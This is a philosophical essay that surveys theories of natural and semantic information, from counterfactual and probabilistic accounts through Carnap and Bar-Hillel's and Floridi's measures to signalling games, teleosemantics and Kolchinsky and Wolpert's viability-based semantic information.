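In 2006 the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed a definition that uses neither $k$ nor probabilities. On their theory, $x$'s being $F$ carries information about $y$'s being $G$ when both are actual events and the conditional "if y were not G, then x would not have been F" is true. Smoke carries information about a fire if there would have been no smoke without it. The commentary *Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information* quotes the definition, which also requires the conditional to be non-vacuously true. Logicians usually count a conditional as true if its first part is impossible, so without this requirement every event would carry information about every necessary truth.

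The definition does not refer to what a receiver knows, so the empty shell 3 must carry the same information for both players. Cohen and Meskin thought it plausible that both receive the information that the peanut is under shell 4. On their view, only the second player comes to know this, because she also has information from shells 1 and 2.

Andrea Scarantino objected in 2008 that the conditional gives no clear answer in this case. If the peanut had not been under shell 4, it might have been under shell 3, which would make the conditional true, or under shell 1 or 2, which would make it false because shell 3 would still have been empty. The rules of the game do not settle which. On the standard account, by the philosopher David Lewis, we judge a conditional by the possible situation most similar to the actual one, but Lewis held that what counts as similar shifts with context and interest.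 Whether the conditional is true could therefore depend on the receiver's interests after all. Cohen and Meskin replied that they were not committed to any particular account of conditionals, which avoids this difficulty but leaves the shell game undecided.

Hilmi Demir argued in *Counterfactuals vs. conditional probabilities* (2008) that the theory has none of its supposed advantages and that it violates the conjunction principle, which led Dretske to reject a threshold of 0.9. Cohen and Meskin answered that he had considered the wrong situation, one in which both conditions fail. Their answer seems right. Suppose a signal would have been absent without A, and also absent without B. Only one of them has to fail for "A and B" to be false, so the nearest such situation is either the nearest one without A or the nearest one without B, and the signal is absent in both.

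The xerox principle causes more trouble. Suppose a sensor registers light in a room where the lamp is on. If the lamp had been off, the cause would probably have been a blown bulb, and the sensor would have registered nothing. So the sensor carries information about the lamp. The lamp carries information about the mains supply, since it would have been off if the mains had failed. But a mains failure would also have turned on the emergency lighting, and the sensor would still have registered light. So the sensor carries no information about the mains, and the principle fails. This cannot happen if information requires a probability of 1, as Dretske holds, because the emergency lighting would stop the sensor from guaranteeing that the lamp is on. Cohen and Meskin count some limit on the principle as an advantage, since accepting it in full is one of the things that forces a probabilistic theory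 to require certainty.

### Signals that change the odds

Other philosophers kept the probabilities and dropped the demand for certainty. Children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, so a ringing bell never makes it certain that there is a visitor, yet people sensibly go to the door. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information without Truth*, argue that most signals that animals and people rely on are like this. On their theory, spots carry natural information about measles because patients with spots are more likely to have measles than patients without them:

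$$P(\text{measles} \mid \text{spots}) > P(\text{measles} \mid \text{no spots})$$

The comparison with patients who have no spots is essential because two events can occur together in many cases without either raising the probability of the other, as Stegmann explains in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*. If 70% of patients with spots had measles, and so did 70% of those without, the spots would carry no information about measles.

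Scarantino's difference-maker theory of 2015 generalizes this. A signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state in either direction, relative to some background data $d$. He measures the change as

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, d)}{P(s \text{ is } F \mid d)}$$

Shannon's mutual information is the average of such terms. For the newcomer at the shell game, the probability of shell 4 rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which again gives 0.42 bit.

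But this measure leaves out a state's resulting probability, which a receiver also needs to know. A signal that raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 2% adds one bit of support for it, although the patient is still very unlikely to have it. Scarantino therefore defines a signal's content as a list of the possible states, with the change in each state's probability and the resulting value.

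He uses an invented case of fever to argue that information need not be true. Three diseases each have a probability of 10% before the doctor takes the patient's temperature:

| Disease | Probability given fever | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Measles | 99% | +3.31 |
| Flu | 10.01% | +0.001 |
| Dengue | 0.01% | −9.97 |

The philosopher Ruth Millikan held that fever is a natural sign of a disease only if the patient actually has it. Scarantino objects that fever would then be a sign of flu in a patient with flu, however weakly the two are correlated, but not a sign of measles in a patient who turned out not to have measles. He prefers to say that the fever carries a lot of information about measles in both patients. Scarantino and Piccinini agree with Dretske that a signal carries the information *that* a patient has measles only if the patient does, but they think it can carry information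 *about* measles even if the patient does not have it.

Background data also deal with the circularity, since they are sets of propositions that nobody need know. Scarantino's solution requires giving up Dretske's plan to define knowledge in terms of information. He calls this kind of information objective but mind-dependent, in the way that a tree is objectively climbable relative to a squirrel. "Mind-dependent" seems too strong for a relation between a signal, a state of affairs and some propositions. A mind becomes involved when we ask which background data are relevant.

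### Which cases to count

That question is most pressing when the probabilities come from frequencies. On a line that flips more digits in storms, the information per digit depended on whether someone counted the digits from all weathers together. Millikan raised the same problem, the reference-class problem, about bacteria that carry tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, bacteria that swim north along the Earth's magnetic field also swim down, towards the oxygen-poor water they need. In the southern hemisphere, they have to swim south to reach it.

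Suppose a northern bacterium's magnet points north. The probability that there is less oxygen in that direction depends on which cases we count. It is close to 1 if we count only cases in northern waters, and about one half if we count the whole ocean, with equal numbers of cases in each hemisphere. Millikan pointed out that we could even count only the cases inside a star-shaped area drawn around this bacterium. All these frequencies are objective, but nothing in the water determines which of them is *the* correlation between the magnet and the oxygen.

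Dretske's demand for certainty does not avoid the problem. He said that someone who sees Jimmy come through the door does not know it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin brother Johnny. But whether it could have been Johnny depends on which possibilities we decide to count as relevant.

Millikan proposed that the right cases are those that the animal or its species has sampled during learning or evolution. This settles which cases count for the bacterium, since its ancestors lived in northern waters. She recognized that it also changes what natural information is, because signs become more like food or shelter, which exist as such only relative to an animal that uses them. Stegmann finds the same consequence in Millikan's earlier requirement that a correlation must have influenced how organisms use the sign. On that reading, correlations exist independently of organisms but become information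 only for organisms that exploit them.

Scarantino treats Millikan's proposal as a special case of his own, with the sampled frequencies as the background data. That works well for a doctor, who has records and can state her assumptions. A bacterium has no propositions to reason from, so it has background data only in the sense that its ancestors' history shaped it. For simple organisms, then, his theory needs something like Millikan's answer, which makes information relative to a user but not to anyone's attitudes.

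### Why a correlation cannot be false

A theory of thought has to allow for mistakes, but natural information cannot be false. If a state occurs only when there is a bird nearby, it can never occur falsely. If it sometimes occurs when there is an aeroplane instead, then on Dretske's definition it does not carry the information that there is a bird. At most it carries the information that there is a bird or an aeroplane, which is true whenever the state occurs. Similarly, a 0 on the weather station's inverted line always arrives when it is raining, so it carries the information that it is raining, and the only mistake is in what an uninformed forecaster believes.

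Allowing weaker correlations does not explain how information can be false. Suppose a monkey gives an eagle alarm call when there is no eagle. The call still raises the probability of an eagle, so the information that an eagle is now more probable is true. Scarantino and Piccinini accept that natural information cannot explain falsehood and say that only a second kind, non-natural information, can be false. Three rings on a bus bell mean by convention that the bus is full, so they carry false information if a distracted driver gives them in an empty bus. Scarantino and Piccinini equate carrying non-natural information with representing something, and say that it needs explaining as much as thought does.

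Dretske tried to use learning to explain how a state that carries information can also be in error. A patch of blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers gave it the job of carrying that information, and it still means water if they put it in the wrong place. Nobody assigns jobs to brain states, but he thought teaching has a similar effect. A child who learns to pick out birds develops an internal state whose job is to carry the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", that state has occurred without doing its job, and the child has a false belief.

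It is hard to say what the job was without going beyond correlations. If an aeroplane had flown over during the lessons, the child would probably have said "bird" then too, so we could say that the state developed to respond to both birds and aeroplanes, and that the later answer was correct. Dretske had a partial reply for a related case. Whatever is water also contains oxygen atoms, but we can show that a child has learned about water and not oxygen by testing the child with rust or air. With the aeroplane, the same kind of test would show that the child responds to birds and aeroplanes alike. Dretske wants to call the answer a mistake, so he needs a standard for what the state is supposed to do, and the correlation does not provide one.

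Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin went further in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), arguing that basic forms of cognition such as perception have no content. Van den Herik sets out their principle that covariance, the tendency of two things to vary together, does not constitute content. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but if a drought year left no ring, we would not call the rings false. Content must be capable of being true or false, so Hutto and Myin argue that anyone who finds content in perception must explain how it arises in nature. They call this the hard problem of content.

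Their principle is convincing, and Dretske could accept most of it, since he denied that natural information can be false. Their conclusion about perception also requires that nothing else in an animal's life, such as the function that evolution or learning has given its internal states, could make those states true or false.

Van den Herik also argues that natural information explains nothing. In a thermostat, cold bends a metal strip, and the bent strip switches on the heater. If the metal changes with age, the strip may no longer bend far enough to close the circuit. Its shape still covaries with the temperature, but the heater stays off. The strip's physical properties therefore fully explain whether the heater switches on, and mentioning information adds nothing to the explanation.

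Dretske had considered this kind of objection. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause and knock three times again. The pattern of the knocks carries the information that the friend has arrived, but their loudness, which might frighten a fly, does not. Dretske said that information causes a belief when the properties that carry it produce the belief. He granted that in this case we could explain the belief by the pattern alone. But a driver who stops whenever the tank is nearly empty may see the fuel gauge from a different angle and in different light each time. The retinal images may share no physical property that explains why the driver always stops, but they all carry the information that the tank is nearly empty. A thermostat has only one kind of input, so it is a poor test of whether information can explain behaviour.

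## Measuring the content of sentences

A sentence, unlike a correlation, can be false and still have the same content. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, of the University of Chicago, and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel tried to measure how much a sentence says, whether or not it is true. They wrote the report for an electronics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They accepted that Shannon's theory leaves meaning out, but complained that people still drew conclusions about meaning from it.

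### A census of three people

Carnap and Bar-Hillel identified the content of a sentence with the set of possibilities it excludes, so a sentence that excludes more possibilities has more content. They illustrated this with a census of three people, a, b and c, that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. That makes six yes-or-no questions, so there are $2^6 = 64$ complete descriptions. In one of them, a is a young man, b a young woman and c an old woman. The sentence "a is male" is true in 32 of the 64, and its content is the other 32, which it excludes.

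To get from content to an amount, they gave each possibility a probability. The simplest way is to give each of them 1/64. The probability $p(s)$ of a sentence is then the share of the possibilities in which it is true, and they defined two measures:

$$\text{cont}(s) = 1 - p(s) \qquad \text{inf}(s) = -\log_2 p(s)$$

| Sentence | Possibilities left | cont | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is male or female | 64 | 0 | 0 |
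| a is male or b is young (or both) | 48 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| a is male | 32 | 0.50 | 1 |
| a is male and b is young | 16 | 0.75 | 2 |
| A complete description | 1 | 0.98 | 6 |
| a is male and a is not male | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Bar-Hillel and Carnap needed two measures because they had conflicting intuitions about when amounts of information should add up. Suppose someone learns that a is male and then that b is young. Neither fact is evidence for the other, so the second should add as much information as the first, and inf gives 1 bit for each. But the two sentences overlap in content, because each implies that a is male or b is young. The cont measure counts this overlap only once, so the first sentence adds 0.50 and the second only 0.25.

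The inf formula has the same form as Shannon's surprisal, with a logical probability in place of a frequency, so averages of inf behave like entropy and mutual information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagined testing a man called Jones, who has one chance in four of being bright, one in two of being average and one in four of being dull. Learning which he is would give 1.5 bits on average. Their test has three possible results, and the middle one, which comes up half the time, leaves all three chances unchanged. The test gives only 0.25 bit on average, and the remaining 1.25 bits correspond to Shannon's equivocation.

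### Contradictions and theorems

The last row of the table shows the theory's best-known problem. We can see where the infinity comes from by excluding the 64 possibilities one at a time. The first exclusion adds only 0.02 bit. When four possibilities remain, the next three exclusions add 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bit, as in Dretske's shell game. Excluding the last possibility adds infinitely many bits and contradicts the earlier exclusions.

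Carnap and Bar-Hillel replied that information, in their sense, does not imply truth. A false sentence can carry a great deal of information, and a self-contradictory one is, in their words, "too informative to be true".

That is a fair defence of measuring false sentences, but it makes the infinite value sound more meaningful than it is. A player who finds all four shells empty has learned that one of her assumptions was wrong, perhaps the assumption that there was a peanut at all, rather than infinitely much about where the peanut is. An infinite value is better read as a sign that the list of possibilities left out what actually happened.

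The first row of the table causes the opposite problem. Every logical truth carries zero bits, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave the same value to $17 \times 19 = 323$. We can turn any valid argument into a logical truth of the form "if the premises, then the conclusion", so by this measure nobody ever gains information by deduction. Philosophers call this the scandal of deduction.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel replied that their theory describes an ideal receiver with a perfect memory, who knows all of logic and mathematics and draws every consequence at once. They compared this receiver with the physicist's ideal gas, which is useful although no real gas is ideal. They allowed that information also has a psychological sense, in which some people can learn a lot from a theorem. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later tried to define an amount of information that deduction could increase, an attempt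 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as heroic but unsuccessful.

The comparison with gases is reasonable for the census, where anybody can check all 64 cases. It is much weaker for mathematics, where the work is needed only because real receivers, unlike the ideal one, don't already know the results. The same problem arises with Shannon's machine that prints the digits of π, which has zero entropy.

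### Floridi's truth requirement

On Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, "a triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon". Luciano Floridi took this as evidence against their starting assumption that content counts as information whether or not it is true. His *From Data to Semantic Information* (2003) defined information as data that are well-formed, meaningful and truthful, and his *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004) built a measure on this idea.

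He used the same kind of model, with three individuals, two properties and 64 possibilities, but he picked out one possibility as the actual situation. Each sentence then has a distance $\theta$ from that situation, between −1 and +1. The distance of a true sentence is the share of the possibilities in which it would be true, so vaguer truths are further away. He set it at 0 for a complete and correct description. For a false description, $\theta$ is minus the share of its elementary statements that are wrong. The degree of informativeness is

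$$\iota = 1 - \theta^2$$

Suppose that a is in fact male and young, b female and young, and c female and old.

| Report | $\theta$ | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 0 | 1 |
| a is male and b is young | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| a is male | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Any logical truth | 1 | 0 |
| Complete, with one error in six | −0.17 | 0.97 |
| Complete, with three errors in six | −0.50 | 0.75 |
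| Complete, with six errors in six | −1 | 0 |
| Any contradiction | −1 | 0 |

Contradictions and logical truths now both get zero, as Floridi wanted. A nearly correct report can also be more informative than a vague truth, which matches how people use reports. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a caterer who will have 200 guests is better off hearing "201" than "between 100 and 200", though only the second is true. Floridi still denies that the false report is information. He also defined the quantity of information in a true sentence as the area under the curve from $\theta$ to 1, divided by the area from 0 to 1. By this measure, "a is male" has 0.31 of the maximum.

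The details are less satisfactory. Floridi required that only a contradiction have a distance of −1, but his formula gives the same distance to a description that is wrong on all six points. Such a description can still be useful, because anyone who knows that it is wrong throughout can reverse every statement and recover the whole truth, like the forecaster who knows that the weather station's line inverts its digits.

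Floridi also wanted the first steps away from the truth to reduce informativeness more than later ones, but $1 - \theta^2$ does the opposite. The first of six errors reduces it by 0.03 and the sixth by 0.31. Only the quantity he derived from the area under the curve falls fastest at the start. His other reason for the square was that it makes the rate of change, $-2\theta$, linear, which is a mathematical convenience.

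### Does information have to be true?

Floridi's main argument for requiring information to be true concerns adjectives. A male constable is both male and a constable, but a false constable is not a constable. Floridi held that "false information" works like "false constable", because it would be a mistake to call "the earth has two moons" both false and information about the earth's moons. Scarantino and Piccinini answer that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, since anyone who thinks information can be false will say that the sentence is both.

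Floridi also argued that negating every sentence in a chemistry manuscript would destroy information, which could not happen if the negated sentences were information too. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that the manuscript would lose the information it had and gain other information that is worth less. They point out that replacing its chemical truths with an equal amount of true biology would also lose the chemical information, though everything in the manuscript would still be true.

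Their positive case rests on how scientists use the word "information". Psychologists report, for example, that older adults are more likely than young ones to believe false information. If information must be true, as Floridi's definition requires, then scientists who describe cognition as information processing are wrong, since much of what people process is false. In a computer, the same string of digits can serve as data or as an instruction at different times. Instructions are neither true nor false, so if they can carry information, it is hard to see why false data cannot.

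This is good evidence about the sciences of mind and computing, but it does not show that a narrower concept is illegitimate. Scarantino and Piccinini accept that a truth requirement may suit other purposes, such as a theory of knowledge. *A Floridian dilemma* (2019) concludes that the dispute is verbal and recommends a truth-neutral definition, so that misinformation counts as a kind of information. That seems mostly right, since both sides recognise that some meaningful contents are true and some false, and disagree about which of them to call information.

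The choice of definition has some consequences. Lundgren found a counterexample to Floridi's definitions, a sentence that is information if and only if it is not. "This sentence is not information" seems to be such a sentence. If information must be true, the sentence cannot be information, because it would then be false. But if it is not information, it is true, well-formed and meaningful, and so it is information. This may not refute Floridi's definitions, since "this sentence is false" causes similar trouble for any account of truth, and Floridi could use whatever solution works there. In *Does semantic information need to be truthful?*, Lundgren also removes much of the reason for the truth requirement by distinguishing being information from being informative. A contradiction can then have maximal content without informing anybody, because only informativeness depends on truth.

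A more practical difficulty is that nobody can compute $\theta$ without already knowing the actual situation. Floridi acknowledged that his measure assumes complete knowledge of the system, and he noted that in practice people compare a report only with other reports they take to be true. Someone who is still trying to find out how things are therefore cannot use it. She can instead use modern information theory to choose among the descriptions that fit her observations so far, and to revise her choice when new observations arrive. She may still want to know whether the description she chose is correct, which is a reason to doubt that good rules for choosing models let science do without a separate concept of true information.

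Floridi's measure also assigns a sentence the same value for every receiver, although someone who already knows the sentence learns nothing from it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had allowed for this with a relative measure, the inf of the new sentence and the receiver's prior knowledge together minus the inf of the prior knowledge alone. "a is male" carries 1 bit for someone with no prior knowledge, 0.58 bit for someone who knows that a is male or b is young, and 0 bits for someone who knows that a is a young man.

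### Which possibilities and whose words

Once the inputs are fixed, none of these amounts is a matter of opinion. According to Floridi, calculating cont requires an explicit description of the system, a complete list of its possible states, and a probability for each. His own measure also requires an actual situation for comparison. All of these inputs leave room for choice, even in a census of three people.

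The amount of information in a sentence depends first on the probabilities assigned to the possibilities. If all 64 possibilities are equally likely, "a and b are both male" carries 2 bits, and learning it does not make it more likely that c is male. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought this unsuitable for ordinary science, where scientists expect to learn from experience. They therefore considered a second set of probabilities, which gives equal weight to each possible make-up of the community, such as two young men and an old woman. With these probabilities, "a and b are both male" carries 1.74 bits, and then learning that c is male adds 0.58 bit instead of 1. "a and b are both male" excludes the same 48 possibilities under both sets of probabilities, so its content is the same, but it carries a different amount of information.

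The amount of information in a sentence also depends on which predicates are basic. In the census, "a is a young man" combines two basic statements and carries 2 bits. In a language whose only basic predicate is "young man", it would carry 1 bit, because Carnap and Bar-Hillel's rules give every basic predicate the same probability as its negation.

Floridi's distances are even more fragile, because a change of vocabulary can reverse their order. If young men and old women are called "matched" and everyone else is not, a census that records "male" and "matched" can express exactly what one that records "male" and "young" can. Suppose a is a young man. In the original vocabulary, describing a as an old woman involves two errors and describing a as a young woman involves one. In the new vocabulary, the first description is wrong only about sex, while the second is wrong about both sex and being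 matched. Floridi granted that the degree of distance is relative to a language, but then "closer to the truth" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the words.

Experience can give us reasons to prefer some words over others. Carnap and Bar-Hillel noted that a New Yorker can usefully call the weather warm above 75°F, cold below 40°F and temperate in between. In San Francisco, nearly every day would be temperate, so they advised a New Yorker who moves there to redraw the boundaries at 50°F and 60°F. If 95% of days were temperate by the New York boundaries and the rest were split equally between warm and cold, a daily report would carry 0.34 bits on average, compared with 1.58 bits if the three words were equally common. The weather determines which boundaries make reports most informative, but only for someone who already wants to report temperatures with three words.

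Floridi defended a further kind of objectivity, that data can have a meaning without anyone to understand them. Egyptian hieroglyphs, for example, had their meaning before the Rosetta Stone enabled scholars to read them. This is a good reason not to tie meaning to present readers. But the hieroglyphs had their meaning because Egyptians had used them to write, and Floridi deliberately left aside how data acquire a meaning. Carnap and Bar-Hillel likewise began with a language whose predicates already stood for properties. Their theory measures how much information a census return carries, given what "male" and "young" mean. A nerve cell or a bacterium's magnet has no such vocabulary, so something else has to determine what its states are about.

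## The view that content comes from use

When a vervet monkey sees a leopard, it makes a particular call, and the monkeys that hear it run into the trees. Many philosophers and some biologists think that responses like this give signals their content. On their view, a state that correlates with something in the world gains content when a system uses that state to guide its behavior. They have to explain how such use could begin before anyone meant anything, and how it determines what a signal is about.

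### Signals that nobody designed

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest model in 1969. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get a payoff if the receiver chooses it. Lewis called the sender's and receiver's rules a signalling system if together they always lead to the right act. The signals mean nothing in advance, and if both players swap two signals in their rules, they do just as well as before.

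Lewis assumed that the players choose their rules rationally. The philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with learning and natural selection. *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) describes a version with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The sender has an urn of red and black balls for each state, and sends the colour they draw. The receiver has an urn for each colour, containing balls marked with one act or the other, and performs the act they draw. After a success, each player adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. After a failure, they change nothing.

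Suppose that every urn starts with one ball of each kind, and that in the first round the state is 1, the sender draws red and the receiver draws act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now has two red balls and one black, and the receiver's urn for red has two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The chance of success in the next round has risen only from 0.500 to 0.514. But red is already weak evidence for state 1, which now has a probability of 0.57 given red. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved that this process leads to a signalling system with probability 1. Whether red ends up going with state 1 or state 2 depends on luck in the early rounds.

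Natural selection can do the same work in a population where individuals never learn. The share $p(A)$ of individuals with rule $A$ changes according to how the rule's average payoff $U(A)$ compares with the population's average $\bar U$:

$$\frac{dp(A)}{dt} = p(A)\,[\,U(A) - \bar U\,]$$

If 60% of receivers treat red as a sign of state 1 and the rest treat it as a sign of state 2, senders who use red for state 1 succeed 60% of the time, and those who use it for state 2 succeed 40% of the time. The first kind of sender spreads, which then favours the first kind of receiver. An even split among both senders and receivers is also an equilibrium, but any small disturbance upsets it.

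In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms recalls his "bold claim" of 1996 that the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty. The claim holds for the two-state game but not in general. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, found that with more than two states, players whose learning is modelled with urns can get stuck with imperfect signals. For example, a sender might use one signal for both state 1 and state 2 and keep the other two signals for state 3. The receiver must guess between the first two states, so the players succeed two times in three, and neither can do better by changing its own rule alone. Barrett also found that players are more likely to get stuck when the states are not equally common. If one state occurs 90% of the time, a receiver that ignores the signals and always picks the act for that state is right 90% of the time.

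### Content that can be false

Skyrms measures the content of a signal by how much it changes the probability of each state, using the same logarithm of a ratio as Scarantino. Suppose that two states are equally likely and that a signal raises the probability of state 1 to 0.9. The signal's content is then the pair

$$\left\langle \log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5},\ \log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \right\rangle = \langle +0.85,\ -2.32 \rangle$$

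The average of the two numbers, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.53 bits, which is the quantity of information in the signal. A signal that singles out the second of four equally likely states has the content $\langle -\infty, 2, -\infty, -\infty \rangle$. The $-\infty$ entries mark the three states that the signal excludes, so its content is an ordinary proposition.

Content in this sense does not depend on anyone using the signal well. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, point out that the content would stay the same if the receiver switched to the worst possible act in every state. It also cannot be false, for the same reason that content cannot be false in correlation theories. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, suggested that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state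 has its own signal. On this view, the signal in the example would mean state 1, and would be false whenever the sender used it in state 2.

Shea and his co-authors use a simpler measure than Skyrms does. They list the probability of each state given the signal, here 0.9 and 0.1. They then add a second kind of content, functional content, which exists only when learning, evolution or another selection process keeps the players' rules stable and the receiver does not treat all signals alike. They compare each player's payoff with a baseline, the player's average payoff if the receiver chose the best act available without using signals. A state belongs to a signal's functional content if the sender sometimes sends the signal in that state and the receiver's response then earns both players more than their baselines.

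Suppose the sender has poor eyesight and mistakes one state for the other one time in ten. The players get 1 for a right act and 0 for a wrong one, so the baseline is 0.5. They get 1 when the sender gives the first signal in state 1, and 0 when it gives that signal by mistake in state 2. Only state 1 helps to keep the signal in use, so the functional content is entirely state 1, and one signal in ten is false. The signal could even be false most of the time. Shea and colleagues say that the vervet's call means "snake" even if snakes are rarely there, because the cases with snakes are the ones that have made it worth running for the trees. If running had also given some protection from wild dogs, the call's content would be mostly about snakes and partly about dogs.

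Ruth Millikan's theory, which philosophers call teleosemantics, applies the same idea inside a single organism. One part of the organism produces a state and another part responds to it. The state's content is the condition under which the response does what evolution or learning selected it to do. Selection favoured the northern bacterium's magnet because it led to water with little oxygen, so the magnet's state is false if the bacterium is moved to the southern hemisphere. The theory also gives Dretske the standard of error he lacked for the child who calls an aeroplane a bird. The child kept using the word because teachers approved when there were birds. No aeroplane flew over during the lessons, so aeroplanes played no part in that, even if the child would have called one a bird.

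*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) accepts this kind of theory as an explanation of what a state is about, but not of how representation begins. Selection can fix a state's content only if something in the organism already uses the state to guide behaviour. The urn game still makes this assumption. Its signals start with no information, but its players can already respond to signals and register success. The assumption limits the theory but does not make it circular, because a cell can respond to a chemical without representing anything.

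### Scrambling the correlation

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition that does not depend on a system's history and applies to any physical system, whether a rock, a hurricane or a cell. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), they define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to go on existing. Their procedure has five steps:

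1. Divide the world into a system $X$ and an environment $Y$. Choose a time span $\tau$ and specify the probability of each combination of their states at the start.
2. Choose a viability function $V$, which measures how far the system still exists at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the system's entropy with a minus sign. Only a tiny share of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in one of them.
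3. Compare what happens normally with what happens after scrambling the starting correlation completely, which means replacing $p(x,y)$ with $p(x)\,p(y)$. The loss of viability is the value of the information.
4. Scramble the correlation partially, using a function $\phi$ that merges some states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell them apart.
5. Among the scramblings that leave viability unchanged, find the one that preserves the least information. The amount that it preserves is the semantic information:

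$$\mathcal{S} = \min_{\phi}\ I(X_0;\phi(Y_0)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_\phi = V_{\text{actual}}$$

We can scramble the information that rocks have about their fields by swapping rocks between fields. A year later they are in much the same condition as if we had left them alone, so the information had almost no value to them. The same is true of a hurricane that we move to another stretch of warm ocean for an hour. But if birds have hidden food in a forest and we move them to random places in it, they cannot find the food, and more of them die within the year.

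Kolchinsky and Wolpert also worked through a small simulation. Food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely, and an agent in the middle place knows which. The agent moves towards the food, eats once it is within one place of it, and dies if it goes too long without eating. It starts with $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits of information about the food's location. But it can eat immediately if the food is in any of the middle three places, so it survives just as well without distinguishing between them. The three remaining cases have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information.

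This definition makes information one-sided, as content should be. A bacterium has semantic information about the sugar around it, but the sugar has none about the bacterium, even though their mutual information is the same in both directions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value, as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it. This criterion misses some errors that Millikan's account covers. A bird that remembers nine of its ten hiding places correctly benefits from its memory overall, so negative value does not identify the tenth memory as a mistake. The mutant bacterium may also sense the food's direction correctly and respond badly, so its mistake may not be a misrepresentation.

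### How many bits a forager needs

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to a simulated animal looking for food on a square plain. The forager burns fuel as it moves and dies when the fuel runs out. It can sense food up to 4 units away and eat food within 1 unit. When it senses food, it turns towards the food and keeps going in a straight line. The researchers scrambled its information by adding a random error to the direction, up to a fraction $\eta$ of a half-turn either way, so each sighting gives the forager $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits about the direction of the food. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels and measured viability by average lifetime.

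The forager's lifetime hardly changed until the error reached a threshold, and then it fell steeply. The threshold comes from geometry. If the food is 4 units away and the forager can reach 1 unit to either side of its path, it cannot miss while the error is under 14.5 degrees. That corresponds to

$$\log_2\frac{\pi}{\arcsin(1/4)} \approx 3.6 \text{ bits}$$

Above the threshold, the runs lasted about 750 time steps on average, about 15 times as long as a full tank of fuel lasts. Their formula gives an average lifetime of 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts for a forager whose sensor gives no information. The threshold was in the same place for six speeds and four ways of searching when no food is in range, and for the median lifetime instead of the mean.

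However, the bits above the threshold still help a little. A forager that aims slightly wrong takes a slightly longer route. At the threshold, food at the edge of its range is in effect about 4% further away, and each extra bit cuts that excess to a quarter or less, but never to zero. Since an exact direction takes infinitely many bits to specify, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formula, applied strictly, makes the semantic information infinite. Sowinski and colleagues get a useful figure by asking a sensible but slightly different question, which is where lifetime starts to fall sharply.

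Brand, Wang and colleagues made this tolerance explicit in *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), a paper on molecular communication. They simulated a bacterium on a grid of 100 cells, 20,000 times for each condition. The bacterium counts the nutrients in its own cell and the eight around it, keeps going if the count has not dropped, and otherwise turns at random. They scrambled its information by limiting how high it could count. Bacteria that could count to nine survived best, but the team chose to accept a loss of up to 10% in survival. By that criterion, counting to three was enough where nutrients were scarce, and counting to four was enough where they were more plentiful. With no tolerance, the small losses from counting only to five or six would also matter.

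Researchers have since applied the definition more widely. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) uses it on a model planet whose plants regulate the climate, and *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses it in medical engineering. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, report similar thresholds in several models and propose experiments with synthetic cells and with self-copying molecules in a flow reactor. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), a seminar report, concludes from the bacteria that, in general, surviving best does not require having the most mutual information.

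### Flies, dark dots and accidental frogs

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, and in its pond most of these are flies. What is the state in its brain about? The snap fed the frog's ancestors when there was a fly, but also when there was food, and when there was a small dark moving thing that happened to be edible. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot choose between such descriptions if they were true on the same occasions. They come apart on new occasions:

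| The frog snaps at | If the content is "fly" | If it is "food" | If it is "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True | True |
| An edible pellet | False | True | True |
| A lead pellet | False | False | True |

The frog does the same thing every time, so its behaviour cannot settle which column is right. Millikan chose food, because the frog's digestion needs food and the snap would have been useless without it. Karen Neander chose the small dark moving thing, because the frog's visual system has the function of detecting such things and neuroscientists mention them when they explain frog vision. Both answers rest on facts about the frog, Millikan's on its digestion and Neander's on its visual system.

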